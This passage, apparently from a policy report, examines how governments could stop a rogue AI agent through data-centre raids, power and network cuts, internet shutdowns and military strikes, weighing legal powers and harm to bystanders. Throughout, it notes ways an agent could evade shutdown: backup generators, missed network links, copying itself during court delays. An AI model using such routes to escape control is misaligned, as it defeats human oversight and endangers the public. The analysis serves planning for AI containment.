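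The long preparation also gave criminals more time to operate. In November 2016, nearly three years before the raid, attackers used a server in the bunker to help control an attack on 1.25 million Deutsche Telekom routers, according to SecurityWeek. A market hosted there handled almost 240,000 illegal drug sales from October 2016 to May 2019. Police may reasonably tolerate a fairly steady criminal trade while they build a case, but they could not do so with an agent that doubled even once a month, since five years would allow 60 doublings.

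In December 2021 a court in Trier convicted all eight defendants of belonging to a criminal organisation but acquitted them of assisting some 250,000 crimes committed through the hosted websites, as Euronews' *German court convicts eight for operating illegal data centre in ex-military bunker* (2021) reported. Sentences ranged from a suspended one-year term to five years and nine months. The Federal Court of Justice upheld the convictions in 2023. It ruled that the legal protection for hosting companies does not cover a business designed to shield crime from the state, but that assisting a crime requires knowing its essential features.

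The raid was much less successful against the customers. Prosecutors opened 227 further cases but had to drop most of them because they could not identify the people involved, according to *Darknet operators of “cyber bunker” convicted and sentenced in Germany*, a report reposted by Dissent (2021). CyberBunker had never asked for names, and customers made over 90% of payments in Bitcoin. If someone ran an AI agent from such a data centre, police could seize the server and still not know who had started the agent.

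### Gas in a Moscow theatre

Courts have had to decide how much danger a government may impose on bystanders to save them or others. The most extreme cases concern terrorism. In October 2002, Chechen militants took more than 900 people hostage in a Moscow theatre and placed explosives among them. On the third night, Russian forces pumped a narcotic gas into the building and stormed it. They killed the militants, but about 130 hostages died, most of them from the gas.

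In *Finogenov v. Russia* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights accepted the decision to use the gas. States may normally use potentially lethal force only when it is absolutely necessary. The court applied that test less strictly to this decision because the authorities had little time, incomplete information and good reason to fear a mass killing. It considered the gas dangerous but thought the hostages had a high chance of survival if the rescue was effective.

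The rescue was ineffective, and the court found that the way Russia planned and carried it out violated the right to life. Although the authorities had more than two days to prepare, they did not tell medical teams about the gas, the evacuation started late, and many unconscious people travelled to hospital in buses without proper care. The court judged these failures more strictly than the decision to attack because the authorities had more control over the rescue. It also found the later investigation inadequate.

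One objection is that the court judged the decision to use the gas separately from the arrangements for medical treatment, although the two depended on each other. If the gas was acceptable only because most hostages would survive with prompt treatment, using it without arranging that treatment was unacceptable. Russia also never disclosed exactly what the gas was, so the judges could only estimate how dangerous it was. A government could conclude that secrecy and urgency will make courts more lenient. However, if courts required officials to have full knowledge before any rescue, officials would be unable to act when hostages most need them.

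The distinction between the attack and the rescue is useful for data centres. Officials may have to decide within an hour whether to disconnect a building, and courts should allow for mistakes about what an agent is doing there. But before any crisis, officials can find out which tenants provide medical or emergency services and arrange substitutes. A warning to hospitals may leak, as a warning to Moscow's doctors might have, but officials can send extra ambulances or prepare a second route for emergency calls without naming the target.

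The case concerned gas that directly killed people. A lost service usually endangers people less directly, through a delayed ambulance or a missing medical record, and it is harder to prove that the loss caused a particular death, so we can't assume that a court would find a violation on the same reasoning. The practical advice is still sound, because a death caused by a lost service is as serious as one caused by gas.

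### The airliner that Germany may not shoot down

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany passed a law that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner if hijackers intended to use it to kill people and there was no other way to stop it. In February 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down this power, holding that the state would be treating innocent passengers as mere objects by killing them to save others. The constitution protects human dignity absolutely, so no public benefit can outweigh it.

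The government's defenders argued that the passengers would die in minutes anyway. The court replied that a life has the same protection however short it is likely to be. It also doubted that officials on the ground could be sure in time what was happening aboard, such as whether passengers were about to overpower the hijackers. If only the attackers were on board, shooting the plane down would not violate their dignity, because they had created the danger and could end it by giving up.

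The strongest reason to disagree with the court is that the people on the ground also have a right to life, and the state has a duty to protect them. If the information were certain, refusing to shoot down the plane could mean that the passengers died along with thousands of others. The court answered that the state may protect people only by means that the constitution permits. Whether that is right depends on whether killing someone is worse than failing to save them, and by how much, and philosophers still disagree about this.

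Most harm from closing a data centre falls outside this absolute rule. If a shop loses its website for a day, or slower ambulances slightly raise the risk to many people, the state can weigh that harm against a greater danger. The rule becomes relevant if officials know that a shutdown will kill particular patients whom nobody can move or treat in another way. Even then, withdrawing a service differs from firing a missile, and the 2006 judgment does not settle whether that difference matters legally.

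The court's concern about poor information also applies to data centres. An official who orders a shutdown may not know whether the agent is still in the building, just as the defence minister could not know what was happening in the cabin. This uncertainty is another reason to disconnect racks before destroying anything.

### Warrants and emergencies

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant to be based on probable cause and to describe the place to search and the things to seize. Officers can probably seize a server that an automated agent uses to break into hospitals, since it is an instrument of crime, but not a neighbouring customer's server unless there is reason to think it holds evidence. Since December 2009, federal rules have expressly allowed officers to take storage devices away and search them later, so a search for specific data can still lead to a broad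 seizure.

Limiting the damage to uninvolved businesses is an old problem. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, calls it the Steve Jackson Games problem, after a Texas games publisher whose computers the Secret Service seized in 1990 while investigating hackers. The publisher sued and won more than $50,000. Its victory depended partly on a statute that protects material intended for publication, and that statute would not help most data centre tenants.

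A judge can limit a warrant by requiring agents to copy disks on site where possible, bring an engineer and return unrelated machines by a fixed time. These conditions are easy to meet if agents plan for them. If agents in the Virginia raid had been required to check each serial number before removing anything, most of the 59 unrelated servers might have stayed in place.

Police can enter without a warrant if they urgently need to act and have no time to get one, for example to save a life or stop someone destroying evidence. Courts usually judge this by what officers reasonably believed at the time. AELE, a publisher of legal guidance for police, summarises a case in which four officers entered a family home without a warrant, not knowing that the mother was out. Her son attacked them with a lawnmower blade, and one officer shot him dead. A federal appeals court called the case heart-rending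 but upheld the entry.

But courts are less forgiving when officers fail to look for bystanders. In another case that AELE describes, officers used a flash-bang grenade, which stuns people with light and noise, and a girl suffered post-traumatic stress disorder. The appeals court refused to shield the officers from the lawsuit, holding that using the grenade was unreasonable if they had no grounds to expect violence and had unreasonably failed to check who else was there. By analogy, agents who misread a tenant list should be easier to excuse than agents who never asked for one. But the analogy is untested, and judges might treat the risk from lost computing services more leniently than the risk from a grenade.

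An emergency justifies only the actions needed to deal with it. If an agent is attacking a hospital from one rack, police could probably enter and disconnect that rack. They would then normally need a warrant to search its disks, and the emergency would not justify removing equipment from the next rack.

### When soldiers may take part

Police may not have enough engineers or vehicles for several raids at once, but the armed forces may. In the United States, the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use federal troops to enforce the law unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly allows it. Federal troops can generally lend equipment, give training and share expertise, but they cannot normally search a private building, seize servers or arrest the operator. The Act does not apply to National Guard troops under a state governor's command.

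The main exception is the Insurrection Act, which lets the president use troops to suppress a rebellion, or to enforce federal law when ordinary means are not enough. Congress wrote it with human rebels in mind, so it is poorly suited to a machine that nobody controls. Another law allows military help in emergencies involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It lets soldiers make arrests or carry out searches if this is necessary to protect life immediately and civilian officers cannot do so. Congress could write a similar exception for AI systems outside human control, limited to particular tasks and a fixed number of days.

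Governments have good reasons not to rely on soldiers more widely. Soldiers are trained mostly to fight enemies, and a government used to sending them into private buildings might do so for political purposes. A shortage of personnel is also unlikely to be the main problem. More than 600 officers were available for the CyberBunker operation, while the agents in Virginia seem to have had nobody who could recognise a server.

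Germany has stricter limits. The Constitutional Court's second reason for its airliner judgment was that the constitution did not let the armed forces use military weapons inside the country to help the police in such an emergency. The court relaxed this in 2012 to allow such weapons in exceptional catastrophes, but left its ruling on innocent passengers in place.

### Who pays for the damage

The US Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. Courts disagree about how far this applies when police destroy property in an emergency. In 2015 an armed man suspected of shoplifting hid in the Lech family's house in Greenwood Village, Colorado. During a 19-hour standoff, police used explosives and an armoured vehicle and left the house uninhabitable. The city offered $5,000. In *Lech v. Jackson* (2019), a federal appeals court held that the city owed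 the family nothing under the Constitution, because the police had been enforcing the law and had not taken the house for public use.

*Baker v. McKinney* (2023) reached the same result for a narrower reason. In 2020, a fugitive who had kidnapped a teenage girl hid in Vicki Baker's house in Texas. Police blew open the garage door and fired tear gas through the windows. A jury later awarded Baker nearly $60,000, but a different appeals court overturned the award, holding that the government need not pay for property damage that is objectively necessary in an active emergency to prevent imminent harm to people. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024, although two justices wrote that the question was important and remained open. In 2025 a federal judge ruled that the Texas constitution entitled Baker to the money.

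Under the reasoning in *Lech*, tenants would probably get nothing after a raid on a data centre. Under the rule in *Baker*, they might recover something if there was no active emergency, as in the Dallas fraud investigation. But when police take property as evidence, courts usually reject the claim under another line of cases. In *AmeriSource v. United States* (2008), the government held an innocent company's medicines as evidence until they expired, and a federal appeals court refused compensation. Customers who lost only a service would have an even weaker case.

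German police law is more generous. The states generally compensate people who did not cause a danger but suffered loss because the police acted against them to avert it. If police disconnected a hospital's server to reach an agent in the same rack, the hospital might have a claim, although customers affected only indirectly might not.

The case for compensating tenants is partly fairness, since a few of them should not bear the whole cost of protecting everybody. Compensation would also give authorities a reason to count the losses a raid causes others, which the DigitalOne raid suggests they can easily overlook. The main objection is that officials might delay a necessary raid for fear of the bill, especially if claims from a large cloud data centre could reach billions of dollars. A national fund that covered direct losses up to a fixed amount per customer would reduce that fear, because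 the police force that ordered the raid would not have to pay. But unless the force paid a share, the fund would also remove most of its incentive to be careful.

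## Cutting off electricity and internet access

Authorities can also try to stop a data centre from outside by cutting its electricity or network connections, which doesn't require them to get past the operator or find the right rack. But the utility can usually cut power only to a whole building, and doing so may not turn off any of the servers.

### When a power cut would help

Colgan and colleagues argue that officials would most want to cut power when a moderately dangerous system is running on hardware they can identify and private firms have refused or failed to stop it. That hardware may be harder to find than people expect.

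Running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run a dangerous agent are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the sites where developers train frontier models. Electricity records wouldn't help much in finding them, because a server with eight high-end AI processors draws roughly 10 kilowatts, or 0.05% of the demand of a 20-megawatt data centre. If the agent were running in three buildings, investigators would have to find all three.

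### How data centres run without the grid

Data-centre owners spend heavily to keep their computers running through a power cut. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* (2025), an incident review from the organisation that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes the usual arrangement. When the grid voltage drops, batteries take over instantly and last long enough for a backup generator to start and take over from them. Some sites use a flywheel instead of batteries.

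Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Northern Virginia, which has an unusually dense cluster of data centres, has had three large events of this kind since 2024. On 10 July 2024, a failed part on a high-voltage line caused six brief voltage dips in 82 seconds, and about 1,500 megawatts of demand disappeared from the grid. Bauer (2025), in *Data Center Event*, reports that all of it came from data centres, at about 60 connection points. The data centres' own controls, not the utility, had switched them to backup power, in many cases because they had counted three dips within a minute. Sites with that setting stay on backup until someone switches them back by hand, and most of the lost demand did not return for hours.

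A larger event followed on 22 July 2026. According to PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and much of the mid-Atlantic, a mechanical failure took a line out of service at 7:56 a.m., and data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts switched to backup power. The drop in demand raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts of demand to disconnect. Total demand fell by a net figure of about 3,800 megawatts, or nearly 4%. Operators reduced generation and restored the balance within nine minutes.

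An agent in one of those buildings would have kept working throughout, and presumably would also do so if a utility opened its own switch. We can't tell from these events how long the generators could have lasted, because the grid was available again almost at once. Many data centres store fuel for a day or more and have contracts for further deliveries. To stop the servers, the authorities would have to block the deliveries and wait, or send people in to shut down the generators, which would be a raid anyway.

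Some future data centres may have no grid connection to cut. *Clean energy's role in the AI transformation* (Haq, 2026) reports that by October 2026 developers had proposed more than 115 gigawatts of off-grid gas plants for data centres. Developers will probably never build many of these plants, but a utility will not be able to cut power to a data centre that runs on one.

Cutting off many data centres at once could also endanger the grid, because voltage and frequency rise when a large amount of demand vanishes. Excessive voltage caused the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, with power plants tripping off one after another as it climbed, according to the expert panel of ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. One building is too small to cause this, since the individual losses in the 2024 event ranged from 2 to 85 megawatts. A utility disconnecting a whole cluster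 would need to do it in stages and warn power plants first. It would need to take the same care when reconnecting the buildings, because a sudden return of demand also strains the grid.

Regulators are currently trying to make data centres stay connected to the grid. In July 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to write the first binding reliability standards for them, and NERC and PJM both sent the commission proposals in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). Rules that would make data centres stay connected during brief voltage dips are due in 2027. These measures do not create a power to disconnect a dangerous facility, but they could help in an emergency. Data centres do not yet have to register with NERC, and a register would give officials a list of sites and people to call.

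### Who can order a power cut in the United States

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut power to a rogue AI system. The text of the two main federal emergency powers largely supports this conclusion.

Under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, as printed in the U.S. Code, the Energy Department, which now exercises this authority, can act without notice or a hearing in an emergency caused by a shortage of electricity "or other causes". That is fast enough, but the department may order only temporary connections and the generation, delivery, interchange or transmission of electricity, all of which supply electricity to someone. The department's rules in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, describe the authority in the same way. Government lawyers could argue that an order to deliver electricity elsewhere allows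 a utility to withhold it from a data centre, but a court would probably ask what electricity problem the order solved.

Officials use emergency powers to take data centres off the grid, but they do so to protect the electricity supply rather than to stop automated threats. Around Winter Storm Fern in early 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright let grid operators call on data centres' backup generators. Fortune (2026) explained that until then it had been hard to say whether data centres would reduce their demand in an emergency. Spotlight PA (2026) reported that the Department of Energy issued six more emergency authorisations to PJM and a second grid operator between May and July, but that neither had needed to use them.

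PJM has also proposed a permanent procedure for moving data centres to their own generators when supplies run low, according to Slashdot's *US Grid Operator PJM Proposes Forcing Data Center Off Grid During Emergencies*. Texas already requires sites that use more than 75 megawatts to reduce their demand in a grid emergency, as the Compute Law Blog notes. A data centre can comply with these measures by switching to its generators, which would keep any agent inside running.

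In April 2025, President Trump ordered the Energy Department to issue its emergency orders faster. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* explains that the faster process applies when a grid operator expects to have to interrupt supply to prevent a complete grid failure. Trump's order does not extend the department's emergency authority to dangerous software.

Section 215A, which Congress added in 2015, comes closer. It lets the president declare a "grid security emergency" in writing. The energy secretary may then order whatever emergency measures the secretary thinks necessary to protect or restore the reliability of critical electric infrastructure. The orders can apply to that infrastructure's owners, operators and users. They last up to 15 days, and each renewal requires a new presidential finding.

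The agent that Colgan and colleagues imagined in a shared data centre had entered both utilities and hospitals. Section 215A might apply if the agent were about to disrupt the grid's control systems, but not if it threatened only hospitals. Apart from physical attacks, electromagnetic pulses and solar storms, the law covers only a "malicious act" using electronic communication, and Congress probably did not consider whether a program can act maliciously when no person is directing it. It is also unclear whether a data centre counts as a user of critical electric infrastructure, although the secretary could probably send the order to the utility instead.

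State regulators oversee most electricity supply to individual customers. Their rules generally allow a utility to disconnect a building immediately if its wiring is dangerous, but these rules are meant to prevent fires and electric shocks. A utility that used such a rule to cut off a rogue AI could expect lawsuits from the building's other tenants.

Colgan and colleagues therefore think the realistic option is to go through the courts. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, sometimes within hours. Courts can also require companies that have done nothing wrong to help carry out an order, as the Supreme Court held in 1977 when it made a telephone company assist with surveillance. Courts have not yet decided whether this power extends to making a utility cut off a building full of innocent tenants. Heatmap warns that a court-ordered disconnection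 could take long enough for an agent to copy itself elsewhere.

The white paper's conclusion applies to the electricity supply, and officials may have quicker options. If police made an emergency entry and disconnected the agent's rack, they would avoid both the gaps in electricity law and the problem of backup generators.

### Cutting a building's network links

For a single building, disconnecting the network usually makes more sense than cutting the power. The agent can no longer reach its victims, but the servers stay on, which preserves the evidence in memory. Tenants keep their data intact and can reconnect within minutes once the danger has passed. However, a colocation data centre may have links to dozens of carriers, plus wireless connections, and the agent can stay online through any one that responders miss.

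Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 gives the president emergency power over communications. The president can close radio stations after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a public disaster or another national emergency, but can close facilities for wire communication only after proclaiming a war or a threat of war involving the United States. Fibre-optic cables almost certainly count as wire, so in a national emergency with no threat of war, the president could shut down a data centre's satellite link but not the cables that carry nearly all its traffic.

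No president has used section 706 to shut down internet service, so nobody knows how a court would apply it. The wording also gives a government that urgently wants to close the cables an incentive to blame a foreign state, because doing so would make closing them easier. The RAND exercises suggest that a wrong accusation could badly damage the cooperation the government would need next.

### Shutting down the wider internet

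If a rogue AI had already spread around the world, disconnecting one building would achieve little. Vermeer considers whether the United States could instead shut down the global internet to stop the AI from copying itself and coordinating its copies. The paper examines three systems the internet depends on.

Routing determines the path data takes. The internet consists of many separately owned networks, and each one announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach. If a network withdraws those announcements, other networks can't reach it. Facebook accidentally did this in October 2021 and was unreachable for about six hours. Vermeer thinks that nearly the whole internet would become unreachable if all the largest networks withdrew their announcements at once. However, most of them are probably outside the United States, and automatic monitoring would probably detect and reverse the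 change.

The domain name system is the internet's directory, which turns names into numerical addresses. It has 13 root servers at the top, which 12 organisations run through nearly 2,000 copies around the world. Nine of these organisations are based in the United States and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Vermeer therefore considers the directory the more practical target. But computers store recent answers, so most lookups would continue to work for about a day. A program can also skip the directory and use numerical addresses. The directory exists mainly because people find names easier to remember than numbers, so its loss might hurt people far more than the AI.

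Exchange points are buildings where networks connect. Estimates of how many are active range from about 1,000 to more than 1,500. More than 600 undersea cables are active or planned, and undersea cables reportedly carry over 99% of traffic between continents. A few exchange points handle a disproportionate share of traffic, so disconnecting those and some of the main cables could disrupt most traffic. Vermeer thinks it would be impossible to physically disconnect the whole internet in any useful time. It would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and traffic could still use satellites and the private links that large technology companies have built.

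The organisations that run these systems might also refuse to help. In March 2022 ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, rejected a request from Ukraine to remove Russia's domains, because it considered neutrality essential to its role. An AI catastrophe would be a better reason to comply than a war between two countries. But the operators would have to believe quickly that the catastrophe was real, and they might suspect the US government of other motives.

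Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. Copies would keep running on machines they already occupied, and people would have to find and delete them without email, cloud services or remote access. Vermeer expects severe disruption to industrial control systems, finance, public safety and traffic control. Even in the extreme case the paper assumes, a shutdown would be hard to justify unless responders had a way to remove the AI while the internet was down.

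Responders can struggle when they lose their own networks, as an outage in Canada showed. On 8 July 2022, a configuration mistake at the telecommunications company Rogers cut off more than 12 million customers for about a day. Debit payments failed across the country, and some people could not reach emergency services. Rogers' engineers needed about 14 hours to find the cause, partly because they depended on the failed network to diagnose the fault.

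### How many people die in a blackout

A power cut to one data centre would not normally affect the homes around it. Officials might consider cutting off a whole district or city if they knew roughly where an agent was but not which building it was in. Evidence from accidental blackouts suggests that this would kill people.

On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit about 50 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario. Parts of New York City had no electricity for up to 29 hours. Anderson and Bell (2012), in *Lights Out*, compared deaths in the city on 14 and 15 August with the number expected given the season, the weather and longer-term trends. They estimated about 90 excess deaths, far more than the handful officials had attributed to the blackout. Deaths from accidents rose by 122% and deaths from disease by 25%.

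The estimate for disease is fairly imprecise, with a plausible range of 12% to 41%, and the estimate for accidents is much less precise. But deaths did not dip later, as they would have if the blackout had mostly killed people who were about to die anyway. Most of the excess deaths were from disease, which helps explain why officials missed them. A death certificate for a heart attack does not show that the lift was out of order or the air conditioning had failed.

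The Iberian blackout affected many more people but seems to have killed a smaller share of them. Operators had restored the transmission grid in Portugal within about 12 hours and in Spain within about 16. Spain's national epidemiology centre estimated about 150 excess deaths over three days, an increase of roughly 4%. That is about three deaths per million people, compared with 11 per million in New York. The shorter outage and mild spring weather probably explain much of the difference. Some of the deaths resulted indirectly from people's attempts to cope, including those of three members of a family in Galicia who were poisoned by generator fumes.

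The Spanish employers' federation CEOE estimated the economic cost at €1.6 billion, while the investment bank RBC estimated €2.25 billion to €4.5 billion. Part of the disagreement is over how much of the lost activity was only postponed. A factory can make up lost output by running an extra shift the following week, but a restaurant can't recover the lunch sales it missed.

These were unplanned blackouts of whole regions. A planned cut could be less harmful if officials warned hospitals, chose a mild day and restored the power within hours. But officials pursuing an agent may be unable to wait for mild weather and may have good reasons to keep the plan secret. An agent that had reached the grid's systems might also delay the restoration, and deaths could rise with each day of delay.

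### How much internet shutdowns cost

Governments shut down the internet fairly often, usually to suppress protests or stop cheating in exams. Top10VPN, a website that reviews privacy software, estimates that deliberate shutdowns cost the world economy $7.7 billion in 2024 and $19.7 billion in 2025, with Russia accounting for more than half of the 2025 total.

These figures are rough. The method multiplies the length of a shutdown by the number of people affected and the digital economy's estimated share of national output. It largely assumes that digital business stops during a shutdown and that nobody makes up the lost work later, which exaggerates the cost of short outages. It may understate the cost of long ones, because it leaves out most of the harm to people who miss medical care or emergency warnings. Top10VPN also has a commercial interest, because it earns money when its readers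 buy software for getting around internet restrictions.

The scope of a cost estimate can matter more than the care taken in calculating it. Egypt's government cut off nearly all internet access for five days in early 2011. The OECD put the direct cost at about $90 million, but it counted only lost telecommunications and internet services, leaving out tourism, online shopping and call centres that served foreign companies.

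Estimates from past shutdowns are also a poor guide to a shutdown in a rich country. In a 2016 study for Facebook, Deloitte calculated that a highly connected country would lose $23.6 million a day for every 10 million people. For the United States today, that would be about $800 million a day, or roughly 1% of daily output. This seems much too low for a total shutdown that lasted more than a few hours. Shops could not take most card payments, hospitals would lose access to records held elsewhere, and warehouse staff would not know what to send where. Most national shutdowns leave banks, government offices or some domestic services connected. A shutdown meant to contain a rogue AI could leave few such connections, because the AI could use them too.

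### Two precautionary disconnections

Operators sometimes disconnect their own systems before they know whether an attack has reached them. Early on 7 May 2021, an employee of Colonial Pipeline, which carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast, found a ransom note on a company computer. The attackers had entered the business network, and Colonial did not know whether they could also reach the pipeline's controls. By 6:10 a.m., a little over an hour after the employee found the note, the company had shut down all 5,500 miles of the pipeline.

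Investigators later found no sign that the attackers had reached Colonial's pipeline controls. By then the company had been unable to deliver most of its fuel for five days, and thousands of filling stations had run dry, partly because of panic buying. Shutting the pipeline down was still defensible, since an intruder who controlled it could have caused a spill or an explosion. Colonial handled the recovery less well. Its staff could stop the pipeline in minutes but could not restart it quickly. In 2022 the federal pipeline regulator proposed a fine of nearly $1 million, arguing that the company's failure to plan for a manual restart had made the disruption worse.

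The disconnections of October 2026 were much easier to reverse. On 21 October, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Researchers had found the flaws with the help of AI models, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026). Word of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit them before website owners could install the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

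By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). We can't tell how much the precautions helped. Attackers may have been slower than people feared, or most important sites may have installed the fixes in time.

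The precautions were reasonable even if they proved unnecessary. If limiting access to a site does one unit of harm and a successful attack would do 100, the decision rule for acting early justifies the measure whenever the chance of an attack is above 1%. The BBC and Wikimedia also knew their own systems and could restore access whenever they chose. A government that disconnected the same sites would have known less about what depended on them, and the owners would have had to persuade it to restore access.

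### The shared data centre after an hour, a day and a week

Suppose the other tenants in the colocation case include a regional hospital that keeps its patient records in the building, a card payment processor, and a web host with several hundred small business customers. Of these, only the payment processor has a second site. The table compares cutting only the grid supply with taking the whole building offline, either by disconnecting every network link or by cutting the grid supply and stopping the generators.

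| Time since the cut | Only the grid supply is off | The whole building is offline |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | Nobody loses service, unless a generator fails to start | Hospital staff lose the records and switch to paper. The web host's customers lose their websites and email. Some card payments fail until the payment company moves to its second site. |
| One day | Probably still nobody, if the fuel lasts | The hospital postpones operations and sends some ambulances elsewhere. Small businesses lose a day's orders. Card payments work again. |
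| One week | Every tenant without a second site, if the authorities have stopped fuel deliveries | The hospital is still treating fewer patients, unless it has restored a copy of its records elsewhere. Some small businesses whose only data is in the building may close for good. |

These are informed guesses, but studies of ransomware give some idea of what a hospital would face. McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay (2023) found in *Hacked to Pieces?* that American hospitals treated 17–25% fewer patients in the first week of an attack, and that patients already in hospital when it began were more likely to die. They estimated that such attacks killed between 42 and 67 patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance scheme mostly for older people, from 2016 to 2021. Ransomware often disables hospital equipment as well as records, so losing only the records would probably do less harm.

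Harm to the tenants builds up over time, so a short network cut is much better than a long one. In the earlier worked example, closing the building did 40 units of harm. If taking it offline did one unit an hour at first, a three-hour cut would do only 3 units. Engineers could use those hours to trace the agent's racks, disconnect them and let everyone else back online. The hospital would need a warning before the cut, or at least a phone call as it began, because even a few minutes without records can be dangerous for a patient in surgery.

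Cutting off the agent's network access also helps its victims almost immediately, provided that responders find every link and no copy is running elsewhere. Cutting only the grid supply would not help the victims until the generators ran out of fuel.

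## Bombing data centres and other military strikes

If an automated threat is running in a country whose government protects it, outsiders cannot get a search warrant or ask the local utility to cut the power. They may still be able to bomb the building it runs in. However, most people who have argued for such strikes want to stop someone from building a dangerous AI system, and bombs are much better suited to that than to removing software that has already spread.

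### Enforcing a ban on dangerous training

The best-known argument for strikes comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California non-profit that works on the risk of human extinction from AI. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Yudkowsky replied in TIME magazine with *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He argued that superhuman AI would kill everyone if its makers got safety wrong on the first try, and that learning how to make it safe could take decades.

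Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, the long computations that produce AI models. Governments would track every specialised processor sold. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of them, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to reduce the risk from large training runs.

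One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, thought such strikes made sense for someone who believed the chance of catastrophe was above 99%, but were insane for someone who put it below 20%. The decision should depend instead on how much a strike would reduce the danger compared with how much it would increase the risk of war. If bombing one site cut the chance of extinction from 20% to 10% and added one percentage point to the chance of nuclear war, there would be a serious case for it. If several other countries were training similar systems, the same strike would achieve almost nothing, and even someone certain of catastrophe should oppose it.

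In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Yudkowsky argues that stopping 5% of AI research would delay the disaster only slightly, so force is useful only to protect a ban that already works almost everywhere. He rejects attacks by individuals partly for this reason. He says he mentioned airstrikes openly because wars have begun when one government misjudged what another would fight over. In an earlier reply, reposted in *Eliezer had a response on twitter*, he argues that politics rests on force and that writers should admit it.

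His hardest example is North Korea, which he believes has about 50 nuclear weapons. If it built an unmonitored data centre with stolen chips, he thinks other countries should warn it to shut the site down and, if it refused, destroy the site with conventional weapons. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, since that would end badly for its leaders. He is probably right, but the leaders might mistake any strike on their territory for the start of an invasion.

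*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, turned the idea into a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

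Article XII allows members to take "Protective Actions" if they have credible evidence that someone is trying to develop superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or is about to. These actions include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes. The target can be a member, a country that never joined or one that has left. Except in emergencies, members must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. An attacker must publicly explain what it is targeting and when it will stop, and may not use the strike to take territory or change a government. Other members promise not to retaliate.

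The draft's protection for bystanders is weak, because members must minimise harm to civilians and essential services only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". The review of strikes is also weak. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the council that reviews them decides unanimously, and its only members at first would be the United States and China. Either could therefore block a finding that its own strike was unjustified.

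### Deterrence without a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a different use of the threat of force. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state close to a decisive lead in AI would hold back because it would have to expect rivals to sabotage its project, first by cyberattack and if necessary by bombing its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

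When asked whether they are advocating attacks on other countries, the three reply that they are describing a situation that may soon exist, as Cold War analysts did when they wrote about nuclear deterrence. This is only partly convincing, because they also suggest how to make the arrangement stable, and a threat deters nobody unless some government is prepared to carry it out.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue that the arrangement is stable only if AI projects are highly visible to rival states and easy to sabotage. Security would have to keep out terrorists but not foreign governments. They think AI projects are probably visible and vulnerable enough today, because frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but they say this could change. They rate the risk of war as high.

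Both also helped write MIRI's draft treaty, so they do not object to strikes in every case. The treaty provides for inspections, which may show that a suspicious building is harmless. Without a treaty, a government would have to rely on its spies. A country chosen for inspection must let inspectors in within 24 hours, but the council must approve each inspection unanimously, so the United States or China could veto one on its own territory.

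A banned project could also be fairly small. If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a realistic rate, 16 of them would need about five years to reach the treaty's limit, but 1,600 would need only 18 days. The larger group would draw roughly 2 megawatts and could fit in a corner of an ordinary commercial data centre. Scher and colleagues add that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year, so the projects that matter will get harder to find. This is one reason they want to restrict research into more efficient training and into spreading training across many sites.

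States may also misjudge when a rival has gone too far. Generous and colleagues point out that nobody knows where governments' red lines on AI are, and that a lead of a few months might bring such a large military advantage that a rival would be tempted to attack first. A treaty can replace guesses about red lines with a limit on the number of operations used to train a model. However, that number measures the size of a training run rather than how dangerous the result is, so governments might bomb a harmless project and tolerate a dangerous one. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody knows what scale is dangerous, so they set the limit low and let officials revise it.

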